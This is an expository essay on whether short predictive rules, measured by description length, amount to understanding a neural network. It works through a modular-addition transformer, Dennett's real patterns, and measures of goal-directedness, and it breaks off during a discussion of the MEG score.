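# Do compact predictive rules count as understanding a neural network?

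## The question, and what it means to describe a network briefly

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program does well on a set of examples. Engineers can read every number but often cannot explain how the numbers produce a particular answer. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain this. Some of its results describe the machinery inside a network. Others are compact predictive rules, which are short statements that let a person work out what the network will output without knowing what happens inside it. People disagree about whether having such a rule counts as understanding the network, and the disagreement is easiest to follow in a network small enough to test on every possible input.

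Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network of this size to add two whole numbers modulo 113. This means adding the numbers as usual, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 50 gives 37. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes modular addition as addition on a loop instead of a straight line. Each number ranges from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest. By the end of training, it answered close to 100% of the test questions correctly.

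Suppose the network answers every question correctly. Then anyone who knows the one-line rule (a + b) mod 113 can predict all its answers without running it. What does that person still not know about the network?

### What is inside a trained network

The network is a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind today's language models. It receives each question as lists of zeros, each with a single 1 marking the value of a or b. The network multiplies these lists by stored numbers, adds up the products, applies some simple functions to the results, and repeats this over a few stages. The stored numbers, called weights, are the same for every question once training is over. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change from one question to the next. The network's final output is 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The answer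 with the highest score counts as the network's answer.

Before training, the weights are random. Training means running the network on examples, measuring how far its scores fall from the right answers, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nanda and colleagues did this 40,000 times. Nobody wrote an instruction about addition into the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

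This is why complete access to the weights is not yet understanding. Based on the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues report, their network has roughly 226,000 weights, all open to inspection. A patient person could do by hand every multiplication the network performs on 100 and 50, arrive at 37, and might still have no idea why the answer was 37 rather than 38, or whether the same steps would work on the next pair. The weights determine everything the network does. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accept this for much larger networks in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, though they know nobody who feels able to grasp how those networks process their inputs.

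The rule (a + b) mod 113 has the opposite fault. It is easy to grasp, but it contains no weights, activations or steps of the network's computation. It would be just as true of a pocket calculator or a printed table. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of research on this basis. Behavioural interpretability treats the network as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability examines the activations and the weights that produce them. A mechanistic account describes what particular parts of the network do, so other researchers can test it by changing those parts. Nanda and colleagues offer such an account of their network, in which it places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation.

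The rule is incomplete even as a description of the network's outputs. Over all possible questions, the network produces about 1.44 million scores, 113 for each question. The rule predicts which of the 113 will be highest, but not by how much, or the order of the other 112.

How accurate a rule appears also depends on which questions someone uses to check it. The input distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, on which a researcher has tested a rule or an explanation. Early in training, this network answered nearly all of its roughly 3,830 training questions correctly, but its accuracy on the others remained low. It started to get the others right only after around 10,000 rounds, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. An observer who tested the rule only on training questions would have found it nearly flawless thousands of rounds before it held for the other questions.

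A computer can run all 12,769 possible questions, so nobody needs to make that mistake here. But checking every case soon becomes infeasible as the number of possible inputs grows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small networks that pick out the largest of several whole numbers between 0 and 63. They used four numbers at a time because that was the longest input for which they could feasibly check every case. Four numbers give almost 17 million cases, and five would have given over a billion.

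### Counting the bits

So far "short" has had no measure. The standard one is description length: the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns this measure into a way of choosing between hypotheses. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the observation that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data. A good hypothesis is then one that saves more bits than it costs. In its simplest form the principle recommends the hypothesis with the smallest sum

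L(rule) + L(data given rule).

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and the second is the number needed to state whatever the rule leaves undetermined. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) presents this two-part code as a message to a receiver who already has the inputs and wants the outputs. The sender transmits a model first, then transmits the data using the model.

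The data are the network's answers to all 12,769 questions, in a fixed order. A sender who has noticed no pattern must send each answer separately. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities, so it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits, and the whole list takes roughly 87,000 bits.

A sender who has noticed the pattern can transmit the rule. In Python, the rule takes 20 characters, or 160 bits at the usual eight bits per character. A generous allowance of 300 bits also covers the instruction to go through the questions in order. If the network makes no errors, the sender needs to send nothing else, and the message is shorter by a factor of almost 300.

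Now suppose the network breaks the rule on 1% of the questions, or 128 of them. For each exception, the sender has to transmit a, b and the network's actual answer, at 6.8 bits per number. The list of exceptions takes about 2,600 bits, and the total is still only about 3% of the size of the full table.

| What the sender transmits | Bits for the rule | Bits for the data given the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
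| Every answer, one by one | 0 | 87,000 | 87,000 |
| (a + b) mod 113, no exceptions | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| (a + b) mod 113, 128 exceptions | 300 | 2,600 | 2,900 |
| A lookup table in place of a rule | 87,000 | 0 | 87,000 |

The bottom row matters because a lookup table predicts perfectly. If prediction were the only test, the table would do as well as the rule. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example to explain MDL. The table leaves nothing in the data unexplained, but its own length equals the length it saves, so it compresses nothing.

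Under MDL, a rule can save bits even if it is often wrong. At about 20 bits per exception, this rule saves bits until it fails on nearly a third of all questions. Exceptions that follow a pattern take even fewer bits. If the network answered 0 whenever a was 7, the rule would mispredict 112 answers. Listing them would take some 2,300 bits, but the sender could instead add a clause of a little over a hundred bits to the rule. A rule that compresses the network's answers may therefore be false in places, and the bit count alone does not show whether those places matter.

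The phrase "in a fixed language" also matters because, as Grünwald warns, the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another. A theorem limits this difference for general-purpose programming languages. Switching between two of them changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, however long the data. That constant can still determine the result when there is little data. Here the gap between 300 bits and 87,000 is so large that only a contrived language could close it, such as one with the network's entire table built in as a single command. With less data or a messier rule, the choice of language could decide the outcome.

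The calculation compressed the network's answers, not the network itself. At 32 bits each, its 226,000 weights take up over 7 million bits, about eighty times as much as the table of answers they produce. DeMoss and colleagues tried to compress the weights of networks of the same kind, trained on arithmetic modulo 113. They rounded the weights and simplified the matrices that hold them, as far as they could without moving the training error beyond a set limit, and then ran an ordinary file-compression program on the result. In the networks that went on to generalise, the compressed size rose while the network was memorising its training questions and fell as it began to answer new ones. This method worked 30 to 40 times better than compressing the raw weights, but the results were still too long to give an informative guarantee about accuracy on new questions. The statement "this network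 has a short description" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the outputs or to the weights. A few hundred bits are enough to describe the outputs, but the best compression of the weights that DeMoss and colleagues found did not come close to that size.

### Three questions about one rule

For the modular-addition network, a computer can determine whether the rule is true of the outputs by running the network on every possible input. For larger networks, the answer is always relative to some input distribution.

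A rule can predict what a network does without describing how the network does it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. He imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammars, which allow exactly the same sentences. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each boy learned from only one, and listening to his correct sentences won't reveal which. Similarly, Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may carry out radically different computations.

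The addition network's training history shows that a rule can be true of a network's outputs without being true of its internals, and vice versa. Early in training, the rule (a + b) mod 113 matched the network's answers to the training questions, but Nanda and colleagues found that the network had memorised them. The network later developed a mechanism that does add, before its accuracy on new questions suddenly jumped. The jump came while training was removing the memorised material. For a while, then, the rule was a fair description of something inside the network but a poor description of its answers to new questions.

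Does a person who has the rule understand the network? Whether the network itself understands addition is a separate question, and is the subject of *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A bit count alone cannot settle whether the person understands, because it measures the length of a statement and not how well anyone grasps it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, tie interpretability to a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and liken it to description length. People can usually grasp a short description, but a pupil can recite "(a + b) mod 113" without knowing what "mod" means. Someone who does know can predict every answer and still have no idea which weights an engineer could safely delete, or which ones to change so that the network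 adds modulo 97. If understanding the network includes knowing such things, the rule does not supply it. An account of understanding that leaves them out should explain why.

Four views differ on whether someone who has only the rule understands the network. On the compression view, a rule that predicts the outputs in far fewer bits than it takes to list them is already understanding. On the mechanism view, understanding requires knowing the parts and activities that produce the outputs. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) takes this requirement from the philosopher Carl Craver, who distinguishes models that merely describe or predict a phenomenon from models that explain it. Others want an account of the mechanism that is also short, because a list of 226,000 weights describes the mechanism completely but doesn't help anyone understand it. Gross and colleagues give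 this view a measurable form, in which knowledge of a network's internals shortens proofs about its accuracy. On the purpose view, what a person needs to know about a network depends on what they want to do with it. Gambhir and colleagues similarly hold that the need for interpretability varies from problem to problem.

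## The view that a compressing rule is understanding

On the compression view, a person who knows that the network computes (a + b) mod 113 already understands it, because that rule captures in a few hundred bits everything in an 87,000-bit table. The best case for this view comes from Dennett (1991), who asked in *Real Patterns* whether beliefs exist. People constantly predict what others will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, yet nobody has found a belief in a brain. Many philosophers thought that beliefs must either be things in the head or belong to a mistaken theory that neuroscience will replace.

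Dennett, a philosopher of mind, wanted a position in between and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Anyone who knows where a chair's centre of gravity is can predict when the chair will tip over, even though nobody could find it by sawing the chair open. He contrasted this with a point he made up, the centre of the smallest sphere that would hold every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless for prediction. If beliefs are like centres of gravity, their use in prediction justifies talking about them, whatever the brain looks like inside.

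### Three stances towards one machine

Dennett's earlier book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three strategies for predicting a system, such as a chess computer. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the computer from its materials and the laws of physics, for instance by tracing currents through its circuits. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the currents, assumes the machine works as its makers intended, and works out what its program will do next.

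The intentional stance leaves out the program as well. The observer treats the computer as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose. The observer then predicts that the computer will do whatever best serves those wants, such as capturing a queen when it can do so safely.

Each step away from the physics makes prediction easier and riskier. The design stance fails if a chip is faulty, and the intentional stance fails if the program is weak. Dennett notes that even in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves. Where the predictions conflict, he gives priority to the physical stance over the design stance, and to the design stance over the intentional one. But the more reliable predictions usually take too much calculation to be practical. For people, the intentional stance is often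 the only practical option. Anyone can predict that a person will duck a thrown brick, but not by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from nerve to muscle.

An intentional description is therefore a compact predictive rule that makes no claim about internal parts. Researchers have since built numerical tests of agency on the same idea. Dennett reasoned that such a rule could succeed only if the world contained some order for it to depend on. He needed a way to tell real order from order that an observer only imagines.

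### Finding the bars in 900 dots

Dennett's simplest example is six small pictures, which he calls frames and labels A to F. A program printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars, a pattern he calls bar code. It also corrupted some of the dots at random. In frame D almost every dot is correct. Frames A and C have 25% noise, and frame F has so much that nobody can see the bars.

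Suppose someone has to transmit a frame exactly. The crudest method is a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot and takes 900 bits for any picture. Dennett proposes that a pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He adapts this from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if nothing much shorter than the series will reproduce it. Frame D passes Dennett's test easily, because the sender can describe the bars and then list the few dots that break the pattern.

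If noise means the share of dots with the wrong colour, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits than the 900-bit bit map only when noise is below about 10%. Identifying one dot among 900 takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8, bits. At 1% noise there are nine exceptions, which take 88 bits to list. At 10% the list takes 883 bits, which leaves almost no room to describe the bars themselves. At 25% it takes about 2,200 bits, so by this method frame A contains no pattern, even though anyone can see the bars in it.

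The problem is the method. Listing positions is wasteful when exceptions are common. A better code goes through the dots in order and marks each one as normal or exceptional, with a shorter signal for whichever is more frequent. The ideal signal for something that happens with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. At 25% noise, an exception takes 2 bits and a normal dot takes 0.415. (A code can achieve fractions of a bit by grouping many dots together.) The frame then takes

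225 × 2 + 675 × 0.415 ≈ 730 bits.

Even with fifty bits or so to describe the bars and the noise level, this is well under 900.

| Noise | Exceptions | Bits to list them by position | Bits with the statistical code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
| 33.3% | 300 | 2,944 | 826 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

At 50% noise each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and the sender gains nothing by mentioning the bars. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse illustrated the same gradual loss with checkerboard images, which Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces. Each of the six images takes 65 KB uncompressed. With compression, the cleanest shrinks to 1 KB, the four in between take 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, and the noisiest does not shrink.

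Exact copying is only one possible aim. Someone who cares only that a picture is a bar code with 25% noise would say that frames A and C show the same pattern, even though their wrong dots are in different places. Someone else might ignore the noise altogether, like a person who says that a network "adds modulo 113" and does not mind a few wrong answers.

### How much the length depends on the language

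Frame A needed about 2,200 bits under one code and 730 under another. Dennett's criterion allows for this difference because it requires only one successful description. But if any code is allowed, someone could give any picture a short description by choosing a code to suit it.

Dennett considers a version of this trick in a footnote, where the sender names the six frames and transmits just the letter F. This looks far shorter than 900 bits. He replies that the description has to belong to a general system that could transmit any frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so naming them all would require names as long as the bit map.

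This reply works against a code that consists only of names, but not against a mixed code. Suppose the signal 0 stands for frame F, and 1 means that a bit map follows. This code can transmit every possible frame. It describes the random-looking frame F in a single bit and adds only one bit to the description of every other frame. Under a literal reading of the criterion, F therefore contains a real pattern.

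The remedy is to choose the language before looking at the data. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames but fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ descriptions of 800 bits or less, so whatever language the sender chose, fewer than one frame in 2⁹⁹ can be shortened by 100 bits or more. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a saving that large.

That leaves the choice between languages that nobody has rigged. The invariance theorem, which the last section mentioned without its name, covers this case. Write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the lengths of the shortest programs that print the data x in two general-purpose programming languages, U and V. Then

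|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof takes a few lines. An interpreter for V is a program, written in U, that lets a computer that understands U run programs in V. Placing this interpreter in front of the shortest V program produces a U program that prints x. The shortest U program can therefore exceed the shortest V program by no more than the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so c is at most the length of the longer interpreter.

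An interpreter can easily be thousands of bits long. The saving on a single frame with 25% noise is only about 170 bits, so the theorem does not guarantee that the saving would survive a change of language. Over 10,000 such frames, the saving is about 1.7 million bits, and no ordinary change of language could cancel it. The constant matters a great deal for short rules. Two rival rules for a network might take 300 and 350 bits in one language, and the order could easily reverse in another, so a gap of that size doesn't show that one rule gives more understanding than the other.

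People have something like a preferred language too. Dennett points out that readers would see no bars in one of the noisier frames if it were written in base-16 digits, although the data would be the same. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. On Dennett's account, a pattern is there whether or not anyone can see it. A pattern can therefore be real without helping anyone understand anything, so a definition of understanding has to add something about the person.

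### When two rules both win bets

The criterion requires only some improvement on the bit map, so the same data can contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a long series. Jones uses bar code, which is easy to calculate, and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown uses a much more complicated rule, based on some further order he has found in what Jones treats as noise, and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that the simpler pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich while doing less work and placing more bets.

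Suppose Jones is wrong about a third of the dots and Brown's rule takes 5,000 more bits to state. Under the statistical code, a frame of 900 dots takes about 826 bits given Jones's rule and 258 given Brown's. Brown's rule therefore saves 568 bits per frame, so by MDL Jones's rule is better for a series of up to eight frames and Brown's is better for a longer one. Jones's point about work doesn't affect this result, because description length doesn't include the computation needed to run a rule.

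Dennett thinks the choice between patterns depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the gambler can spare. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics, which is slightly wrong, instead of Einstein's. Some patterns are still better than others. Dennett remarks that astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has grown rich by betting on them, only by selling them.

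Dennett extends the story to beliefs. Jones and Brown each have an account of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. The accounts agree about most of what she will do, and when they differ, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is. Dennett holds that if neither can find a pattern in his own wrong predictions, no deeper fact determines which account describes her real beliefs.

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points to mathematical results that narrow this freedom. These results apply to the statistical process that generates a signal, not to one particular series. For such a process, researchers can construct a smallest model that predicts as well as any pattern in the signal allows, and Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in 2001 that this model is essentially unique. So there can be a single best rule for anyone who wants maximum predictive power. Jones and Brown both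 accept less than the maximum, and the theorem does not show which of their rules is better.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that Dennett's tests rule out nothing. Any data can be written as any pattern plus a remainder. Measurements of sea height, for example, contain a simple bulge around the equator from the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and smaller variations from tides, currents and wind. Each pattern is noise to someone who studies one of the others. McAllister then supposes that a real cause produces pattern P, and that P compresses the data better than a bogus pattern Q. An experimenter could rearrange the other causes to change the noise until Q compresses the new data better, even though the cause of P is still operating. He concludes that compression cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones, and that if any pattern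 is real, all of them are.

The conclusion goes too far here. Dennett never required a real pattern to be the best compressor available, so he can accept both P and Q when both give descriptions shorter than the bit map. An arbitrary pattern plus an irregular remainder is not shorter, and nobody could use such a pattern to win bets. But McAllister's experiment does show that whether a rule compresses depends on the data as well as the rule. Similarly, the addition rule at first fitted only the network's training questions.

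### A chess player made of flickering cells

Dots on a page have no real behaviour, so Dennett turns to the mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life. It is played on a grid of square cells, each of which is either on or off. At each tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. Nothing is random or hidden, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid's next state perfectly.

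Some configurations behave like objects. A five-cell pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, and a configuration called an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks. No cell ever moves, but an observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict what will happen without calculating every cell. These predictions can sometimes be wrong, because stray debris can break a glider.

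Enthusiasts have shown that such pieces could form a working general-purpose computer. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells. A computer of this kind could run a chess program. The screen would look like a haze of flickering dots, but an observer who guessed that it was playing chess, and worked out which configurations stood for which moves, could predict what came next by looking for a good move instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Because the rule for updating the cells is only a few lines long, much of the saving is in calculation rather than in the length of the description.

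The example strongly supports the compression view. The first observer could know the law and the state of every cell and still miss the most important thing about the scene, just as someone could have every weight of the addition network without noticing that it adds.

The short description may not be enough. An observer who knew only that the cells were playing chess could not say which cells to remove to stop the machine from castling. To predict the cells from chess moves, the observer also needs a scheme that matches cell configurations to moves. That scheme is knowledge about the machine's parts, which the rules of chess do not supply.

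### Does the pattern have to be inside?

As Dennett presents him, the philosopher Jerry Fodor did not think the success of a rule about beliefs was enough to establish that beliefs are real. The pattern that people see dimly in behaviour also had to exist, more clearly, in the structure of the brain. Fodor expected the brain to contain something like sentences in an inner language of thought. An orderly process would generate the pattern, and mistakes and accidents would blur it before it appeared in behaviour. The program that produced the frames works this way. It contains an instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white ones, and it adds the noise afterwards.

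Dennett answers that behaviour can be orderly without any inner rule describing that order. Many small events can add up to something close to an ideal order, and processes such as natural selection favour such results. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, although those principles are not written anywhere in the bird.

Dennett made a second set of frames to show how this can happen. He scattered black dots more thickly around five evenly spaced centres, with no edges. Then a simple procedure chose small vertical strips of three dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. Repeating it gradually produced black bars with fairly sharp edges, although no instruction in the process specifies a bar ten dots wide. The two sets of frames differ because the second process more often puts an edge one dot out of place, but he argues that it can be rational to ignore this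 and describe both sets as bar code.

He also argues that such patterns are causally important. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Knowing what the sign means to passers-by helps predict the size of the crowd more than knowing its colour or typeface, and an experimenter can check this by changing the sign. In the same way, a good compact rule does more than record past answers, because it predicts what will happen when someone changes the input. The rule for the addition network, for example, predicts the effect of changing the question from 100 + 50 to 101 + 50.

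Dennett argues that if a rule predicts behaviour well and takes fewer bits than a full listing, then there is a real pattern in the behaviour. To conclude that someone who has the rule understands the system, we also need the premise that knowing the pattern in a system's behaviour amounts to understanding the system. *Real Patterns* contains no argument for that premise. Dennett says that people's power to interpret one another depends on their power to predict, but that they also care about things other than prediction.

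If "understanding the network" means understanding which answers it gives, the premise is easy to accept but doesn't cover the network's internals. If the phrase includes the internals, a defender has to show that a short rule for the outputs reveals how the network produces them. Dennett's reply to Fodor counts against this. He defended bar code by showing that two quite different processes can produce it, so someone who knows that the frames show bar code still doesn't know which process produced them. The two processes also have to be modified differently. To widen the bars in the first set, a programmer would change a ten to a twelve, but the process behind the second set has no ten to change.

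### What a person has to be able to do

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. Both the description and the ability to unpack it must be in the person's mind. He measures the description's length with the same two-part sum that MDL uses.

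Wilkenfeld's main example is a mathematical proof. He knew a graduate student who memorised a long proof in logic, word for word, to write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers only the main idea and a few rules and can rebuild the rest. Wilkenfeld takes understanding to consist in this ability to produce the proof from much less remembered information.

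The history of astronomy seems to support this view. According to an essay in The Transmitter, Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets with impressive precision for a thousand years, and Newton's theory barely improved on its accuracy. Newton added compression, since one law covered orbits, falling apples and tides. But Newton's law was also a claim about the force that moves the planets, so we can't tell from this case whether people gained understanding from the law's brevity or from its claim about causes.

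Wilkenfeld holds that understanding depends on compressions that people can actually use, so not every saving of bits counts. A person might shorten the text of a proof by noticing that a symbol recurs through part of it, yet understand the proof no better. He replies that people would hardly ever remember a proof this way. He also considers scientists who rely on computers. A scientist who knows only which button to press for a set of predictions does not understand much, because the computer produces them. Someone who runs a copy of the addition network whenever they want an answer is in a similar position. Someone who has the rule can work out the answers unaided, and on this account understands something that the button-presser does not.

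On Wilkenfeld's own definition, how well a person with the rule understands depends on what they are trying to understand. The rule could hardly do better at generating the table of 12,769 answers, so the person understands the answers very well. But they don't understand the network's weights and activations at all, because the rule generates no information about them.

He does resist the idea that understanding requires knowing causes. Mathematicians understand theorems, which have no causes, and in some contexts the main thing to understand about the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is its effect, the First World War. But he is willing to grant that anyone who asks why an event occurred may be asking for its causes, and then only causes will answer the question. "Why did the network answer 37?" is naturally a question of this kind. The fact that 150 leaves a remainder of 37 when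 divided by 113 shows why 37 is the correct answer, but it does not explain how the network came to give it.

Wilkenfeld makes a further concession that limits how much the bit count can establish. He discusses 22 data points that roughly follow a simple curve. Someone could store them as the curve plus the exact error at each point, or as a complicated formula, with powers up to the tenth, that passes close to all of them. If the complicated formula is the shorter description, he accepts that it gives more understanding of those 22 points, but not of any others. The simple curve is better only because it also predicts new points. On this account, short rules are valuable largely because they avoid fitting noise, and checking a rule on one fixed set of inputs doesn't show that it avoids this.

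### How much work the interpreter does

Millhouse accepts much of Dennett's approach but doubts that compression can play the role Dennett gave it. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), he argues that the practice of data scientists undermines the idea that a high-level model is a compressed version of a system's detailed behaviour. The chess player in the Game of Life illustrates one difficulty. A computer can restore a picture from a compressed file, but nobody could restore trillions of cells from the prediction that White will take a rook, because the prediction briefly describes the moves and leaves out nearly everything about the cells.

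It also relies on the scheme that turns cells into moves, and compression alone does not measure how much of the pattern comes from that scheme. A Santa Fe Institute research brief gives this as Millhouse's reason for thinking compressibility insufficient. With a complicated enough scheme, an observer could "find" a game of chess in almost anything. For example, they could record a cloud's successive states and declare that each one stands for the corresponding move in a famous game.

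Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, therefore proposes a stricter criterion. A system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's physical states into the states the pattern describes. *Geometry Matters* explains that the translation is simpler when physical states that stand for the same thing resemble one another and differ from those that stand for something else. The cloud fails this test because its translation is only a list of arbitrary pairs, while a real chess computer passes because the same kind of configuration stands for a rook throughout the game.

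For the addition network, the result depends on which claim is being tested. To show that the outputs follow (a + b) mod 113, the translation only has to pick the highest of 113 scores, which a very short program can do. Nanda and colleagues also claim that the network places numbers on circles and rotates them. To support that claim under Millhouse's criterion, a short program would have to read the angles off the network's activations. A program that needed a separate entry for each of the 12,769 questions would not count. Someone who has only the rule cannot run this second test, because it requires the activations.

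## Goals and beliefs as short rules for predicting AI systems

Anyone who knows where the cheese is can use the short description "It wants the cheese" to predict a mouse's next move. Dennett gave no procedure for deciding when such a description predicts a system better than a plain account of how the system reacts. Computer scientists have since developed a way to calculate which predicts better. Others have fitted goals and preferences, which serve as compact predictive rules, to language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

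### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system that produces a series of actions. A device description maps the system's inputs directly to its outputs. An agent description names something that the system's actions optimise, such as closeness to a piece of cheese. An observer can describe any system in both ways, so the researchers ask how strongly its behaviour favours one description over the other.

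The observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half, then divides that half among the particular descriptions of that kind. In the general form of the proposal, a description that takes ℓ bits to state has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves it. The observer multiplies each weight by the probability that the description gave to the actions that followed, and adds up the results for each kind. If M_d is the total for devices and M_g the total for agents, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

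P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

For any single description, this amounts to MDL's two-part sum, because multiplying a weight of 2^(−ℓ) by a probability p corresponds to adding ℓ and log₂(1/p) bits. Each bit of difference between two descriptions' sums doubles the odds in favour of the one with the smaller sum.

An invented example shows how the comparison can change. A mouse runs through a maze with a single fork, and the cheese is always on the left. Suppose the device description, "always turn left", takes 8 bits to state and the goal description, "goes to the cheese", takes 20. Both predict every turn, so the device description is favored by 12 bits, or odds of 4,096 to 1. Further runs through the same maze don't change these odds.

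Now suppose someone places the cheese on the left or the right at random in each new maze, and the mouse finds it every time. The device description then needs a list of turns, which adds one bit per maze, while the goal description still takes 20 bits.

| Mazes with the cheese placed at random | Bits for a list of turns | Bits for "goes to the cheese" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 4,096 to 1 for the device |
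| 6 | 14 | 20 | 64 to 1 for the device |
| 12 | 20 | 20 | Even |
| 20 | 28 | 20 | 256 to 1 for the agent |

The goal becomes the better description after about a dozen mazes, and only because the mazes varied. This result also depends on which device descriptions the observer considered. The rule "turn towards the smell" mentions no goal but predicts every turn. If it took 15 bits, it would be a better description than both of the others for as long as the smell and the cheese were on the same side. Orseau and colleagues see a similar near-tie in the thermostat, where "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

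Their experiments used a marker that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the square in front of it, while an agent headed for one of the balloons and sometimes took a wrong step. The researchers gave the four goals equal weight instead of weighting them by length. Flexibility still counted against the device model, because it had to spread its probability over a huge number of possible reaction tables. Their results, converted into bits, were as follows.

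| Path of the marker | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| A roundabout route to a balloon | 121 | 104 |
| Following the walls | 29 | 66 |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

The method can give a high probability to a poor description, as it did for the random path. A plain list of the path's 100 moves in four directions takes 200 bits, and neither description was shorter. The formula still gave the device description a probability of 92%, because it splits all the probability between the two descriptions.

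The comparison between goals and devices also depends on how planning is counted. A program that calculates the shortest route to a balloon is itself a mapping from inputs to actions, so it counts as a device too. By the same argument as the invariance theorem, a goal can then be shorter than the best device description by no more than the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. But agents would then get no penalty for the time they spend planning, and almost everything might look like an agent, so they suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. They call the resulting probability subjective, and it does depend partly on which penalties the observer chooses.

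A system can have a high probability of being an agent without planning. One of their examples is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. The short description works even though, in their words, the system may be "entirely reactive".

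### How much a goal helps prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two labels with a score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better than random guessing an observer can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. A utility function represents the goal by assigning a number to each outcome. For the mouse, it might be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

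A goal alone does not yield a prediction, because a system could pursue it skilfully or badly. For each level of success that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behaviour that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) When the system makes a single choice, this behaviour has the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β · U(d′, s)),

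where U(d, s) is the average utility of taking action d in situation s. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the system takes the best action more and more reliably. The score is then

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where π is the system's actual behaviour, n is the number of available actions, and E_π is an average over the situations and actions that occur. For a series of decisions, the terms are added together before averaging.

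Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that action a probability of 80%, and the score is 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms used in the paper). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit (0.69), the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. A goal that the system cannot affect scores zero.

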